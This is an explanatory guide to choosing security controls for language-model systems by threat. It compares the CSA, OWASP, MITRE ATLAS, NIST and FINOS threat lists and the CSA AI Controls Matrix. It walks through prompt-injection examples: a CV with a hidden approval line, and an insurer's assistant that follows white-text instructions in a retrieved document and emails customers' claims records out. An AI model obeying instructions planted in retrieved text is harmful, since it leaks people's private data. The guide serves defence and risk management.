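# Choosing security controls for generative AI by threat: model manipulation, data poisoning, data disclosure and model theft

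## What does it mean to choose controls by threat?

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. Companies and public bodies build them into help desks, search tools, coding assistants and agents that send email or change files. These systems can fail in all the ways other computer systems do, and in a few ways of their own. To reduce these risks, their owners use controls, which are technical or organisational safeguards such as disk encryption or a rule that a second person must approve each payment.

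Published lists offer hundreds of controls, and hardly anyone can implement all of them. Choosing by threat means listing what could go wrong, making a table of which harms each control makes less likely or less serious, and picking controls from that table. The main alternative is to adopt a fixed set of controls for every system of a given class.

### The parts of a language model system

The model is only one part of what an organisation has to protect. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) also counts the prompts, document stores, tools, monitoring and human operators as part of the system. This wide definition is useful because an attacker who cannot access the model can often reach one of the other parts.

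An insurer, for example, might have an assistant on its website. When a customer types a question about a claim, the insurer's software searches a collection of policy documents for relevant passages and combines them with the question and the insurer's standing instructions. The combined text is the prompt. The model computes a reply, which may include a request to use a tool, for instance to open a claim in the insurer's database, and the software carries out that request. A record of the exchange goes into the logs.

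| Part | What it is | Who may run it | Who else may reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The text a model learns from, including smaller sets for later adjustment (fine-tuning) | The model's developer; the organisation using the model, if it fine-tunes | Anyone whose web pages, files or feedback end up in the data |
| Weights | The numbers that training produces; in effect, the model itself | The developer, or whoever has downloaded a copy | Insiders; anyone who handles the files on the way |
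| Prompt | Everything the model receives for one answer | The organisation using the model | Users, and the authors of any document that the software adds |
| Retrieval store | The documents a system searches for material | The organisation using the model, or a search supplier | Anyone who can add or edit a document |
| Tools | Programs the model can call, such as email or a database | The organisation using the model, or an outside service | Makers of plug-ins; authors of whatever the tools return |
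| Logs | Records of prompts, answers and tool calls | The organisation using the model, and often the model's provider | Operators and support staff |
| Hosting | The computers, network and storage underneath | A cloud company, the model's provider or the organisation itself | Ordinary intruders |

The controls an organisation can apply depend on which parts of the AI system it runs. According to *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework that picks existing US government controls to meet AI threats, most organisations acquire a large model because training one costs too much, and they have little or no way to judge the risk of running it. An insurer that rents its model over the internet cannot screen the training data or secure the weights, but it can question the supplier and write conditions into the contract. For this reason, the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue from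 the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, divides responsibility for its controls among the parties.

### Threats, risks and what remains

A vulnerability is a weakness in how people designed, built or run a system, which someone can exploit or set off by accident. A threat is something an attacker may do, or an accident that may happen, that would harm the system or its owner. Risk takes in both how likely the event is and how much harm it would do; NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) defines it as typically a function of the two. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency.)

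Suppose the insurer's assistant can open every customer's file. That access is the vulnerability, and the threat is that a stranger gets the assistant to reveal somebody else's medical claim. As a control, the insurer lets the assistant open only the file of the customer who has logged in. A thief with a stolen password can still open that customer's file through the assistant. This is residual risk, the risk that remains after the chosen controls are in place. According to Kressel and colleagues, organisations have to accept, transfer or ignore this risk, or manage it by other means such as insurance.

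Security specialists sort the harm under three headings. Confidentiality means that information reaches only people with a right to it. Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys it, and availability means that people who need the system can use it in time. All three terms cover a little more when applied to language models. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang put the standing instructions under confidentiality and the correctness of the model's behaviour under integrity. Availability can suffer when someone floods the service with long prompts that take a lot of computation to process.

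Four threats make up much of what language models add to ordinary security work:

- Model manipulation means making a model behave as its owner did not intend through the text that reaches it; the chief case is prompt injection, text that a model takes as instructions although its operator meant it as data or would not allow it. A job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening tool to approve it for interview.
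- Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from or looks up, so that its behaviour changes. Someone alters the bank details on a company's internal page about paying a supplier, and the office assistant then gives the wrong account number to everyone who asks.
- Sensitive data disclosure is the release of confidential or personal data through a model, its inputs, its outputs or its logs. A clerk asks the office assistant about pay bands and gets a colleague's salary, because the search ran over a folder that the clerk could never have opened.
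- Model theft means obtaining a model without permission, by copying its weights (weight theft) or by imitating it from its answers (model extraction). A competitor puts a great many questions to a paid service and trains a cheaper model on the replies.

These threats overlap in practice. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe an attack in which a poisoned document in a retrieval store carries hidden instructions, which lead the model to reveal its system prompt and to use a tool with more rights than it needed. The attack combines manipulation, poisoning and disclosure. Blocking any one step may be enough to prevent the worst of the harm, so an organisation need not buy a separate defence for each threat.

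### A fixed set or a list of threats

NIST's *Selecting Security and Privacy Controls* describes two ways to choose from a control catalogue, a published list of controls such as NIST's SP 800-53. An organisation can start from a baseline, which is a set of controls assembled in advance for a class of systems, or it can start with no controls and select them through its own process.

An organisation chooses among NIST's security baselines by impact. It first rates separately how much harm a loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability would do, using low for a limited effect, moderate for a serious one and high for a severe or catastrophic one. The highest of the three ratings sets the level of the whole system. If the insurer rates its assistant moderate for confidentiality and integrity and low for availability, the assistant gets the moderate baseline. If adding medical records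 raises the confidentiality rating to high, the whole system moves to the high baseline, which also has stricter availability requirements. NIST's reason for this rule is that a breach of one objective usually ends up affecting the others.

The main advantage of this approach is uniformity, which lets hospitals, banks and government agencies compare systems and trust one another's. It also makes audits easy, because the auditor uses the same list of controls for every system of a class, and the organisation must account for each control and give a written reason for any it leaves out.

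The impact rating measures how bad a loss would be but hardly considers who might cause it or how, so a payroll database and a chatbot can have identical baselines. NIST's three security baselines all omit two controls in the catalogue that are obvious choices against particular threats. One, against poisoning, covers provenance, the record of where components and their data came from. The other, against disclosure, filters a system's output. The baselines also don't account for insiders or "advanced persistent threats", skilled attackers who stay in a network for a long time, though both are among the people a developer would most fear when protecting its model's weights. NIST acknowledges this and says that organisations facing such attackers will likely need more controls.

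Selection by threat starts from the threats. It uses a threat-to-control mapping, a table showing which controls reduce which threats. The organisation strikes out the threats that do not apply, ranks the rest and uses the table to choose controls for them. The insurer does not hold any model weights, so its supplier has to guard them. Prompt injection ranks near the top because the insurer's customers upload documents, and limits on the assistant's ability to open claims are an early priority. A company that trains its own models and sells access to them might rank the same threats in almost the reverse order.

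NIST suggests that organisations may need to choose controls by threat when a system is highly specialised, has a narrow purpose or requires protection from a specific set of threats. This can cost less than starting with a baseline and adding and removing controls until it suits the system, and it directs effort to where the organisation expects attacks.

The chosen controls can be no better than the list of threats, because a threat that nobody wrote down gets no control. Two teams with the same system may also choose different controls for good reasons, which makes auditing slow. A full table can mislead because it shows only that each threat has some control listed against it, and that control may work badly.

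Most organisations therefore start from a baseline and adjust it, which NIST calls tailoring. US federal agencies must in any case implement a minimum set of controls from the catalogue. In tailoring, an organisation drops controls that do not apply, substitutes equivalents for those it cannot manage, and adds others to meet threats that the baseline left out. Organisations use a list of AI threats mostly at this stage.

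It is hard to say how much tailoring organisations actually do. HITRUST, which runs a competing control framework, argues in its guidance *Step 2 Specify Controls* that NIST's process does little to ensure that organisations tailor consistently or, more often than not, that they tailor at all. HITRUST has an interest in making this criticism, but if it is right, many baselines described as "adjusted" have not been changed.

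A group of organisations can also adjust the controls once and share the result. A set of additions and changes fitted to one kind of system is called an overlay. NIST is developing a series of overlays for AI. In October 2026 it renamed the series *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, after an executive order changed the government's term for AI. By then the project had released a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, but no finished overlay for language models.

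### Where selection happens

Choosing controls is one step of a longer process. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) sets out seven, which NIST's *About the Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) summarises roughly as follows:

1. Prepare: get the organisation ready to manage security and privacy risks.
2. Categorize: rate the system and its information by the harm that a loss would do.
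3. Select: choose controls from SP 800-53 on the basis of a risk assessment. **Selection happens here.**
4. Implement: put the controls in place and record how.
5. Assess: check that they are in place, work as intended and produce the desired results.
6. Authorize: have a senior official decide, given the risk, whether the system may operate.
7. Monitor: keep watching the controls and the risks to the system.

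The baseline follows from step 2, where the organisation considers harm. The threat list has to be ready by step 3, so someone must draw it up earlier, during preparation or as part of the risk assessment. The list is useful again at step 5, when the organisation can test a control against the attack it was bought to stop. If a new attack appears during monitoring, the organisation may have to return to step 3.

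### Why ordinary controls are necessary and fall short

A language model runs on ordinary computers, and NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes its security as "closely intertwined" with theirs. An intruder with an administrator's password can copy the retrieval store, read the logs and perhaps steal the weights without sending the model a prompt. Access rules, encryption, software updates and backups therefore matter as much here as in any other system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI, likewise notes that the damage from an attack may depend on weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure as well as in the model. It adds that the statistical nature of these systems exposes them to kinds of attack that traditional software does not face.

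One reason is that a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. Older technologies had the same problem and fixed it by separating the two. Telephone networks once carried their control signals on the same line as the voice, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. This ended when AT&T redesigned the switch and a new standard moved the commands to a separate channel (Schneier, 2024, *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*). Databases had SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries fixed this by passing the command and the user's text separately, so that the database can never run the text as a command.

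Nobody has an equivalent of the parameterised query for language models. The insurer's instructions, the customer's question and the passages from the retrieval store all reach the model as one run of text, and the model predicts what comes next from the whole of it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that developers can mark some text as data, or train a model to give priority to its instructions, but that they are then imposing a distinction that does not exist in the technology itself. Those measures lower the odds of a successful attack but do not give the guarantee that a parameterised query gives.

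The other reason is that no one can inspect line by line what a model has learned. A buyer of ordinary software can, at least in principle, read the source code and find a line that sends data to a stranger. A model's weights are a vast collection of numbers with no such line to find, and Kressel and colleagues call models "essentially opaque". Testing helps, but it covers only the inputs someone thought to try, and a poisoner may have chosen a trigger that no tester would guess.

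Opacity also affects disclosure. If a model's weights change after exposure to sensitive information, Kressel and colleagues advise assuming that the information is now part of the model and protecting the model accordingly. A company that fine-tunes on patient records should protect the resulting weights as carefully as the records, because it cannot inspect the weights to confirm that they hold no patient names.

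Both problems are reasons to put protections in the parts around the model, where an organisation can still set hard limits on which files the software opens and which tools it runs. Some risk remains even then, and David C concludes that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system whose security cannot tolerate it.

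## How do the main lists name and divide the threats?

It is easier for an organisation to start from a published list of threats than to write its own, but it then adopts the divisions that the list's makers chose. The main lists cover many of the same attacks, but their makers had different aims. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) needed headings for sorting controls, OWASP wanted to warn developers, MITRE tracks what attackers do, and NIST wanted common terms for research and policy.

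### The Cloud Security Alliance's nine categories

Model manipulation, data poisoning, sensitive data disclosure and model theft are the first four of nine categories in the CSA's taxonomy. Burke, Capotondi and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model (LLM) Threats Taxonomy*, define the nine roughly as follows:

1. Model manipulation: evading detection, or getting the model to produce inaccurate or misleading results, for instance by prompt injection.
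2. Data poisoning: corrupting the data that trains the model.
3. Sensitive data disclosure: exposing or leaking confidential information that the service processes or stores.
4. Model theft: gaining access to the model, or copying it, without permission.
5. Model failure or malfunctioning: software bugs, hardware failures, operating errors and hallucinations (false answers that sound convincing).
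6. Insecure supply chain: weaknesses in components and services from third parties.
7. Insecure apps or plugins: weaknesses in the add-ons that work with the model.
8. Denial of service: flooding the service so that legitimate users cannot reach it.
9. Loss of governance or compliance: failing to meet laws, industry standards or internal policies.

These categories mix different kinds of threat. Manipulation is an attacker's act, an insecure supply chain is a weakness, and loss of compliance is a consequence. Mixing them does little harm when the categories are used to sort controls, as the CSA does in its AI Controls Matrix, but it makes categories overlap. For example, a flawed plugin from an outside supplier fits both the sixth and seventh categories.

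Burke and colleagues define two of the threats in ways that matter for choosing controls. They limit poisoning to training data, although they count the documents in a retrieval store among the assets to protect. Their definition of poisoning also includes errors and biases that were in the data from the start, so it does not require an attacker. They describe model theft as "distillation", a form of extraction, but their definition also covers unauthorised access to the model itself and so includes weight theft.

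The taxonomy is becoming outdated. It relies most on the 2023 edition of NIST's catalogue of attacks, which NIST has since replaced, and it has no category for an agent with too much power to act.

### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a community of security specialists known for its ranked lists of software risks. OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August. The table lists the entries in the order reported in SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, along with each entry's number in the 2025 edition.

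| 2026 rank | Risk | What it covers | 2025 number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Text that the model wrongly takes as instructions | LLM01 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Leaks of personal or confidential data | LLM02 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | More power to act than the task needs | LLM06 |
| 4 | Supply chain | Compromised models, data or software from outside | LLM03 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Corrupted data or a tampered model | LLM04 |
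| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use of computing power or money | LLM10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | False answers that people believe | LLM09 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Leaks of standing instructions and other text not meant for users | LLM07 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in retrieval stores | LLM08 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Passing the model's output unchecked to other software | LLM05 |

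According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition of OWASP's LLM list kept all ten categories from the year before, reordered eight and renamed "system prompt leakage" to "hidden context exposure". OWASP also has a separate list for agents, released in December 2025, which includes goal hijacking and rogue agents.

For the first time, OWASP compared its experts' ranking with a large collection of real incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that there were 7,714 incidents and that the ranking is still based mainly on a community vote. The vote and the incident data differed in several places. Invicti, which sells security software, reports that prompt injection, the top risk, almost missed the list.

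OWASP numbers threats by rank, so the numbers are awkward as permanent labels. LLM02 was insecure output handling in the 2023 edition (*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, 2026) but sensitive information disclosure in the 2025 edition. If a table of controls cites LLM02 without a year, a reader can easily apply the controls to the wrong threat.

### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Like ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks, ATLAS is organised by tactics and techniques. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at some stage, such as getting into the system or stealing data, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Each tactic and technique has a permanent identifier, such as AML.T0051 for prompt injection.

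The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics. Fourteen correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, and the other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. In AI Attack Staging, the attacker prepares the attack, for instance by training a stand-in for the target model and testing inputs on it. MITRE notes that attackers can do some of this preparation offline, which makes it hard to prevent.

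ATLAS is growing quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) counted 66 techniques in September 2025, and CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* counts about 101 techniques and 57 case studies in the May 2026 release. MITRE now issues a release every month, so an organisation that uses ATLAS should record which release it used and check later ones for new techniques.

MITRE also grades each technique by the evidence for its use. "Feasible" means someone has shown that it works in research, and the higher grades are "Demonstrated" and "Realized". *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter on the ATLAS website that sorts techniques by this grade. An organisation short of money could use it to deal first with attacks that criminals already carry out.

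ATLAS offers less guidance on how to defend against the threats it lists. *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025), from CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, says ATLAS lacks the defensive playbooks that make ATT&CK practical. ATLAS does list mitigations, and Cunningham and Dotter report more than ten new ones.

### NIST's attack classes and FINOS's ten threats

NIST AI 100-2, the 2025 catalogue by Vassilev and colleagues, sorts attacks by several properties. One is whether the attack happens during training or after the model is in use. Another is the attacker's goal, which may be to make the system unavailable, make it behave wrongly, extract private information or, with generative models, get around restrictions on use. The catalogue also sorts attacks by what the attacker knows and can reach, such as the training data, the model itself, its answers to queries, or a web page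 it will read.

An organisation can use these properties to narrow its list. The insurer can rely on its supplier to handle attacks on the model's training, but not attacks by people who control a document its assistant will read. NIST's catalogue does not rank the attacks, and it is a poor guide to accidents because it deals with attackers.

FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, publishes a shorter list for cloud services, called *Threats*. It has ten entries specific to generative AI, numbered CCC.GenAI.TH01 to TH10, and imports 13 more from a general cloud list. Some of the ten can occur without an attacker, such as "model version drift", in which a supplier updates a model and systems built around the old version start to fail. The list has no entry for model theft, perhaps because a bank that rents a model does not own one that could be stolen.

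### The four threats across the lists

The table below shows how all five lists cover the four threats. It divides poisoning and theft into two parts each because several lists treat those parts differently. OWASP's numbers are from 2025, and each is followed by its 2026 rank.

| Threat | CSA (2024) | OWASP | MITRE ATLAS | NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | FINOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model manipulation | Model manipulation | Prompt injection: LLM01, now 1st | LLM Prompt Injection: AML.T0051; LLM Jailbreak: AML.T0054 | Direct prompting attacks; indirect prompt injection | TH01 |
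| Poisoning of training data | Data poisoning | Data and model poisoning: LLM04, now 5th | Poison Training Data: AML.T0020 | Poisoning attacks | TH02 |
| Poisoning of a retrieval store | No clear category | Vector and embedding weaknesses: LLM08, now 9th | RAG Poisoning: AML.T0070 | Indirect prompt injection | TH02 |
| Sensitive data disclosure | Sensitive data disclosure | Sensitive information disclosure: LLM02, now 2nd | LLM Data Leakage: AML.T0057 | Privacy attacks | TH03 |
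| Model extraction | Model theft | Unbounded consumption: LLM10, now 6th | Exfiltration through the model's query interface: AML.T0024 | Model extraction, a privacy attack | None |
| Weight theft | Model theft | No entry of its own | Exfiltration via Cyber Means: AML.T0025 | No separate class | No AI entry; unauthorised access is in the general cloud list |

Matching entries are only roughly equivalent because an ATLAS technique describes what an attacker does, while a CSA category mostly describes what goes wrong. One category can therefore correspond to many techniques. For example, customer records might leak because someone tricked the assistant, stole an employee's password or broke into the server that keeps the logs. The CSA would call all three sensitive data disclosure, but they are different techniques in ATLAS, and stopping one does little against the others. An organisation can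 use the CSA's categories to decide which losses to prevent and the ATLAS techniques to identify the attacks it has to block.

The lists also differ in whether they cover accidents. CoSAI gives the example of Samsung engineers who pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT to get help with debugging. OWASP counts this as sensitive information disclosure, because its entry covers leaks with or without an attacker. MITRE ATLAS has no technique for it, because its techniques describe what adversaries do and the engineers were not attacking anyone. Its definition of *LLM Prompt Injection*, for example, starts with an adversary who crafts malicious prompts. A company that used only ATLAS might protect its own assistant against data theft but never tell staff what they may paste into other companies' assistants.

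Model theft is the hardest of the four threats to follow across the lists. It had its own entry in OWASP's first list in 2023, but the 2025 edition dropped that heading and moved extraction into unbounded consumption. *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that this category covers both copying a model through its query interface and "denial of wallet", or running up the owner's bill. The grouping makes some sense because both attacks usually take many queries, so a limit on queries hinders both. But copying the weights from a server takes no queries, and none of OWASP's ten headings names it. The CSA's older list is more useful here, at least as a reminder of model theft.

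Poisoning of a retrieval store is also easy to overlook. FINOS counts it as data poisoning because its definition covers embedding data, the numerical form in which many retrieval stores index their text. The CSA's definition excludes it because the attack doesn't alter the training data. A poisoned document that contains instructions can instead go under model manipulation, but one that contains only a false bank account number has no obvious category.

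OWASP has tried to reduce this confusion by cross-referencing NIST, ATLAS and CWE (a standard list of software weaknesses) in its 2026 edition. OWASP (2026) has also announced an open crosswalk to other security frameworks. These references save work, but two entries with different boundaries are still not equivalent.

### One incident under several names

Suppose the insurer's software adds customers' uploaded documents to the retrieval store. A fraudster uploads a repair estimate containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any assistant reading it to look up recent claims and email them to an outside address. Weeks later an employee asks the assistant what a new roof usually costs. The search returns the estimate, the software copies its text into the prompt, and the model follows the hidden instruction. It retrieves customers' records from the claims database and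 uses the email tool to send them to the outside address.

This incident fits three rows of the table. The upload poisons the retrieval store (AML.T0070), the hidden line manipulates the model (AML.T0051), and the email discloses sensitive data (AML.T0057). The incident would also count as excessive agency under OWASP's list, because the assistant could send records to a stranger without anyone's approval. The FINOS entry for disclosure fits badly, since it describes data that a model has memorised, whereas these records came straight from a database.

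Researchers have shown that such combinations work in real products. In "ChatGPT Plugin Privacy Leak", one of the 2023 cases behind MITRE's ATLAS, text from a malicious website reached ChatGPT through a plugin. The attacker could take control of the chat session and extract the conversation history, so the case involved both model manipulation and data disclosure.

Many incident forms have a single field for the type of threat. The insurer's privacy officer would probably write "disclosure", and the mapping would then lead to controls such as filtering the assistant's output. A security engineer might write "prompt injection", which would lead to controls on what the model reads. Either choice leaves out poisoning, so perhaps nobody will ask why a customer's upload went into a store that employees' searches rely on. Poisoning will also have a count of zero when the insurer next ranks its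 threats by past incidents.

The same problem may affect larger collections of incidents. People who report a breach usually know what leaked but often don't know how, so prompt injection is likely to go unrecorded more often than disclosure. This could partly explain why prompt injection came out so low in OWASP's incident data, though the classification method would also matter.

It is better to label each step of the incident, because this records each point where a control might have stopped the attack. BUBT, a university in Bangladesh, did this in an exercise with a very similar attack. It labelled the planting of the hidden instruction as indirect prompt injection, under the tactic Initial Access, and the step where the model followed the instruction as prompt injection, under Execution. Another analyst could reasonably have called the planting RAG Poisoning, so labelling by steps does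 not remove all disagreement.

Researchers have also tried classifying threats without a single label. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang record the stage, the security objective, the attacker's capability, the mechanism and the type of defence in separate fields, and do not treat the names of attacks as mutually exclusive. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) starts from the system's structure. For a healthcare assistant, it combines threats from ATLAS and OWASP's list with conventional ones, and assigns them to eight security boundaries across the system's components. The insurer could do the same on a small scale by asking what might go wrong where uploads enter the store, where retrieved text enters the prompt, and where the model's requests reach the email tool.

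When a mapping gives one incident several labels, the insurer should record the loss once, against the incident, and use the labels only to find controls. Otherwise, if the stolen records cost the insurer €300,000 and the incident appears under poisoning, manipulation and disclosure, adding up the three rows gives a loss of €900,000.

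## How does the AI Controls Matrix link controls to threats and to organisations?

The Cloud Security Alliance built its nine threat categories into the AI Controls Matrix, a free spreadsheet with one control per row. Some columns show which threats a control applies to, and others show which kind of organisation should carry it out. An organisation needs both sets of columns to choose well, because its supplier may be the only one able to carry out a control that suits the threat.

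### From cloud controls to AI controls

The matrix was developed from the CSA's Cloud Controls Matrix, an older catalogue for checking the security of cloud services. *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (Catteddu, 2025) announced the AI version in July 2025, with 243 controls in 18 domains. Version 1.1 followed in June 2026 with 247 controls in the same domains. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes the AI matrix as a superset of the cloud matrix, so an organisation that already follows the cloud matrix can build on its existing work.

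Seventeen of the domains come from the cloud matrix and cover subjects such as encryption, data centres, staff and access rights. One inherited control, HRS-03, requires a policy against leaving confidential data in view at an unattended desk. The CSA added the eighteenth domain, Model Security, in the first version. Its 13 controls cover topics including the training process, scanning model files for hidden attacks, testing and hardening models, checking that nobody has altered them, and the risks of openly available models. Three of the controls concern documentation.

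The AI Controls Matrix also adds controls for AI outside its Model Security domain, so an organisation that reads only that domain will miss some of them. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)*, controls inherited from the cloud matrix have an extra set of checks from that matrix. The logging controls have these checks up to LOG-14, and the two without them, LOG-15 and LOG-16, are additions that cover the monitoring of model inputs and outputs.

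### What the spreadsheet records about each control

Catteddu lists five attributes, which the CSA calls pillars.

| Attribute | Possible values | What it helps an organisation decide |
|---|---|---|
| Control type | AI-specific; AI and cloud; cloud-specific | Which controls its existing cloud security may already cover |
| Applicability and ownership | One of the parties that supply or use the service, or several together | Which controls it must carry out and which it must ask others about |
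| Architectural relevance | Physical, network, compute, storage, application, data | Which technical team should do the work |
| Lifecycle relevance | Preparation, development, evaluation and validation, deployment, delivery, service retirement | When the work is due |
| Threat category | The CSA's nine categories | Which controls bear on the threats it is worried about |

Suppose the insurer wants to protect its assistant against manipulation. It filters the spreadsheet for controls linked to that threat, then for those that are wholly or partly the responsibility of the company that builds the application. It can set aside controls that matter only during model development. It then compares the remaining controls with the ones it already has.

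If the insurer used the type column to keep only the AI-specific rows, it would leave out access rights and other general controls that limit what a manipulated assistant can do.

The insurer also has to filter for more than one threat. The repair estimate with the hidden instruction, described earlier, involved poisoning, manipulation and disclosure. The insurer should therefore look at every control marked for any of the three, because requiring all three marks would exclude a control that stops only one step of the attack.

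The CSA's definitions limit what such a filter can find. They restrict data poisoning to training data, so filtering for it may miss controls for a poisoned retrieval store. A company that sells access to its model would have to read the controls marked for model theft to tell which address weight theft and which address extraction.

Bregkou gives four steps: scope the AI systems that need protection, select controls, implement them and assess the result. At the second step, an organisation selects controls according to its role and its systems. The result is close to a baseline, since two application builders with quite different attackers would get the same list. An organisation can also use the threat column to filter controls by threat, but this is not the CSA's main advice, so the organisation has to choose to do it.

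### Two controls in detail

MDS-01 covers the security of the training pipeline, the code, data and computers that turn training text into a finished model. Its specification, the short statement of what an organisation must achieve, is very general. The organisation must have policies, procedures and technical measures that keep the pipeline secure, and must review them regularly.

The working detail is in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), which set nine tasks for the company that trains the model:

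1. Keep an up-to-date list of trusted sources of code.
2. Review the pipeline's code regularly and test it for weaknesses.
3. Restrict who may view, change or deploy the code, and require multi-factor login.
4. Update components from outside and scan them for known flaws.
5. Train developers in secure coding.
6. Divide the pipeline into stages and protect each one separately.
7. Audit the pipeline regularly.
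8. Prepare a plan for incidents.
9. Write down procedures and responsibilities, including how much risk the company accepts.

Most of this is ordinary software security applied to training code, which makes it harder for an intruder or a dishonest employee to tamper with the pipeline. But none of the nine tasks involves examining the training text, so they would do little against someone who plants false pages on the web and waits for the developer to collect them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) go a little further and include checks on how the company uses and secures its datasets, but securing a dataset doesn't remove any false pages it contained when it arrived. Other controls deal with the data itself.

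LOG-15, input monitoring, requires an organisation to log and monitor everything that goes into a model, along with details such as the time, source and user. The implementation guidelines recommend keeping these logs encrypted in one central place, letting only certain staff read them, and running automatic checks for suspicious activity. They also recommend limiting how long the logs are kept and having a procedure to follow when something looks wrong.

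LOG-15 helps an organisation notice an attack and work out afterwards what happened, but it does not block anything. AIS-09 covers filtering and blocking inputs. How much LOG-15 helps depends on what the organisation counts as input. In the insurer's case, the employee only asked what a new roof costs, and the dangerous line came from a retrieved document, so a log of employees' questions would miss it. The insurer would have to log the whole prompt, including the text that its software added.

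Logging all content helps against manipulation but can increase the risk of data disclosure. If customers describe their illnesses to the assistant, the log fills up with medical details and becomes worth stealing. Under the CSA's auditing guidelines, auditors should check that logs capture sensitive information only if the organisation needs it and protects it properly. This is hard to reconcile with a requirement to log all content, so the insurer would have to compromise, perhaps by masking names and deleting the content after some weeks.

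### How the work divides between organisations

Cloud companies have long divided security work with their customers, an arrangement called "shared responsibility". The cloud company might guard the building and the machines while the customer decides who gets a password. Language model services involve more parties, and the *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) defines five roles. The CSA publishes separate guidelines for each role on implementing and auditing the controls.

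The table shows what three controls require of each role. The third, MDS-08, concerns checksums, which are short codes computed from files. Altering a file changes its checksum, so comparing checksums reveals tampering with a stored model. The entries for the cloud provider come from the checks that the CSA gives its auditors.

| Role | What it does | MDS-01, training pipeline | LOG-15, in addition to the steps common to all | MDS-08, checksums |
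|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Trains and distributes models | The nine tasks above, plus safe storage of credentials, and logging | Offer configurable logging and security settings | Compare checksums at least once a year and when the model changes hands |
| Orchestrated service provider | Runs a platform that connects models to an organisation's systems | None | Keep each customer's logs separate; provide unified dashboards or alerts | The same comparison |
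| Application provider | Builds applications for end users | None | Nothing further | The same comparison |
| AI customer | Uses AI services or applications | None | Follow the rules on use; review the logs for misuse | Require evidence from the application provider |
| Cloud provider | Supplies the computers, storage and network | Secure the buildings, networks and storage used for training | Give customers their own logs and nobody else's; record its own staff's access | Monitor stored models and raise an alert if one changes |

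The work differs a great deal between roles for MDS-01 and much less for LOG-15. Nearly all of the LOG-15 guidance is identical for the four roles other than the cloud provider, and three of those roles each have one sentence of their own. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* add nothing to the common steps, although the application provider is often the only party that knows which parts of a prompt came from the user and which from a document.

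An organisation can have more than one role. The insurer is a customer of the company that rents it a model, and it is also an application provider because it built the assistant on its website. The role it chooses affects how much work it takes on. Among the first nine Model Security controls, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* list work for the customer under only one, the checksums. The application provider has work under seven of the nine and the orchestrated service provider under four, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)*. If the insurer thought of itself only as a customer, it could write "not applicable" against controls it ought to consider.

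However, some of an application provider's tasks require it to hold a copy of the model. The insurer cannot compute the checksum of a file it has never had, so it would do better to follow the customer's version of MDS-08 and ask its supplier for evidence. The CSA makes a similar allowance for MDS-07 (model hardening), exempting the other parties because the work requires access to the weights.

"Not applicable" means that somebody else has to do the work. If an intruder corrupts the supplier's training pipeline, the insurer's customers still get bad answers, so the threat should stay on the insurer's list with the supplier's name beside it. The insurer's own control is a contract and a way of checking that the supplier keeps to it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* reflect this. For audit policy, a customer's auditor checks whether procurement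 policies and contracts state what audits vendors must undergo. For a model provider, the same control concerns its own training data, model design and testing.

### The questionnaire and the STAR levels

Few suppliers would let the insurer's staff inspect their training systems, so the CSA provides a standard set of questions, the AI Consensus Assessment Initiative Questionnaire. The current edition has 320 questions based on the controls in the matrix. An organisation can answer them about itself or send them to a supplier, which can reuse its answers for other customers.

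The CSA also runs an assurance programme called STAR for AI, similar to its programme for cloud services. For Level 1, an organisation submits its completed questionnaire to the CSA's registry, so the entry is the supplier's own account of its security. For Level 2, an outside auditor certifies the organisation. A Level 1 entry is still useful to a buyer because specific answers on record are harder for the supplier to deny later, but the insurer should ask for evidence on the few controls it depends on most.

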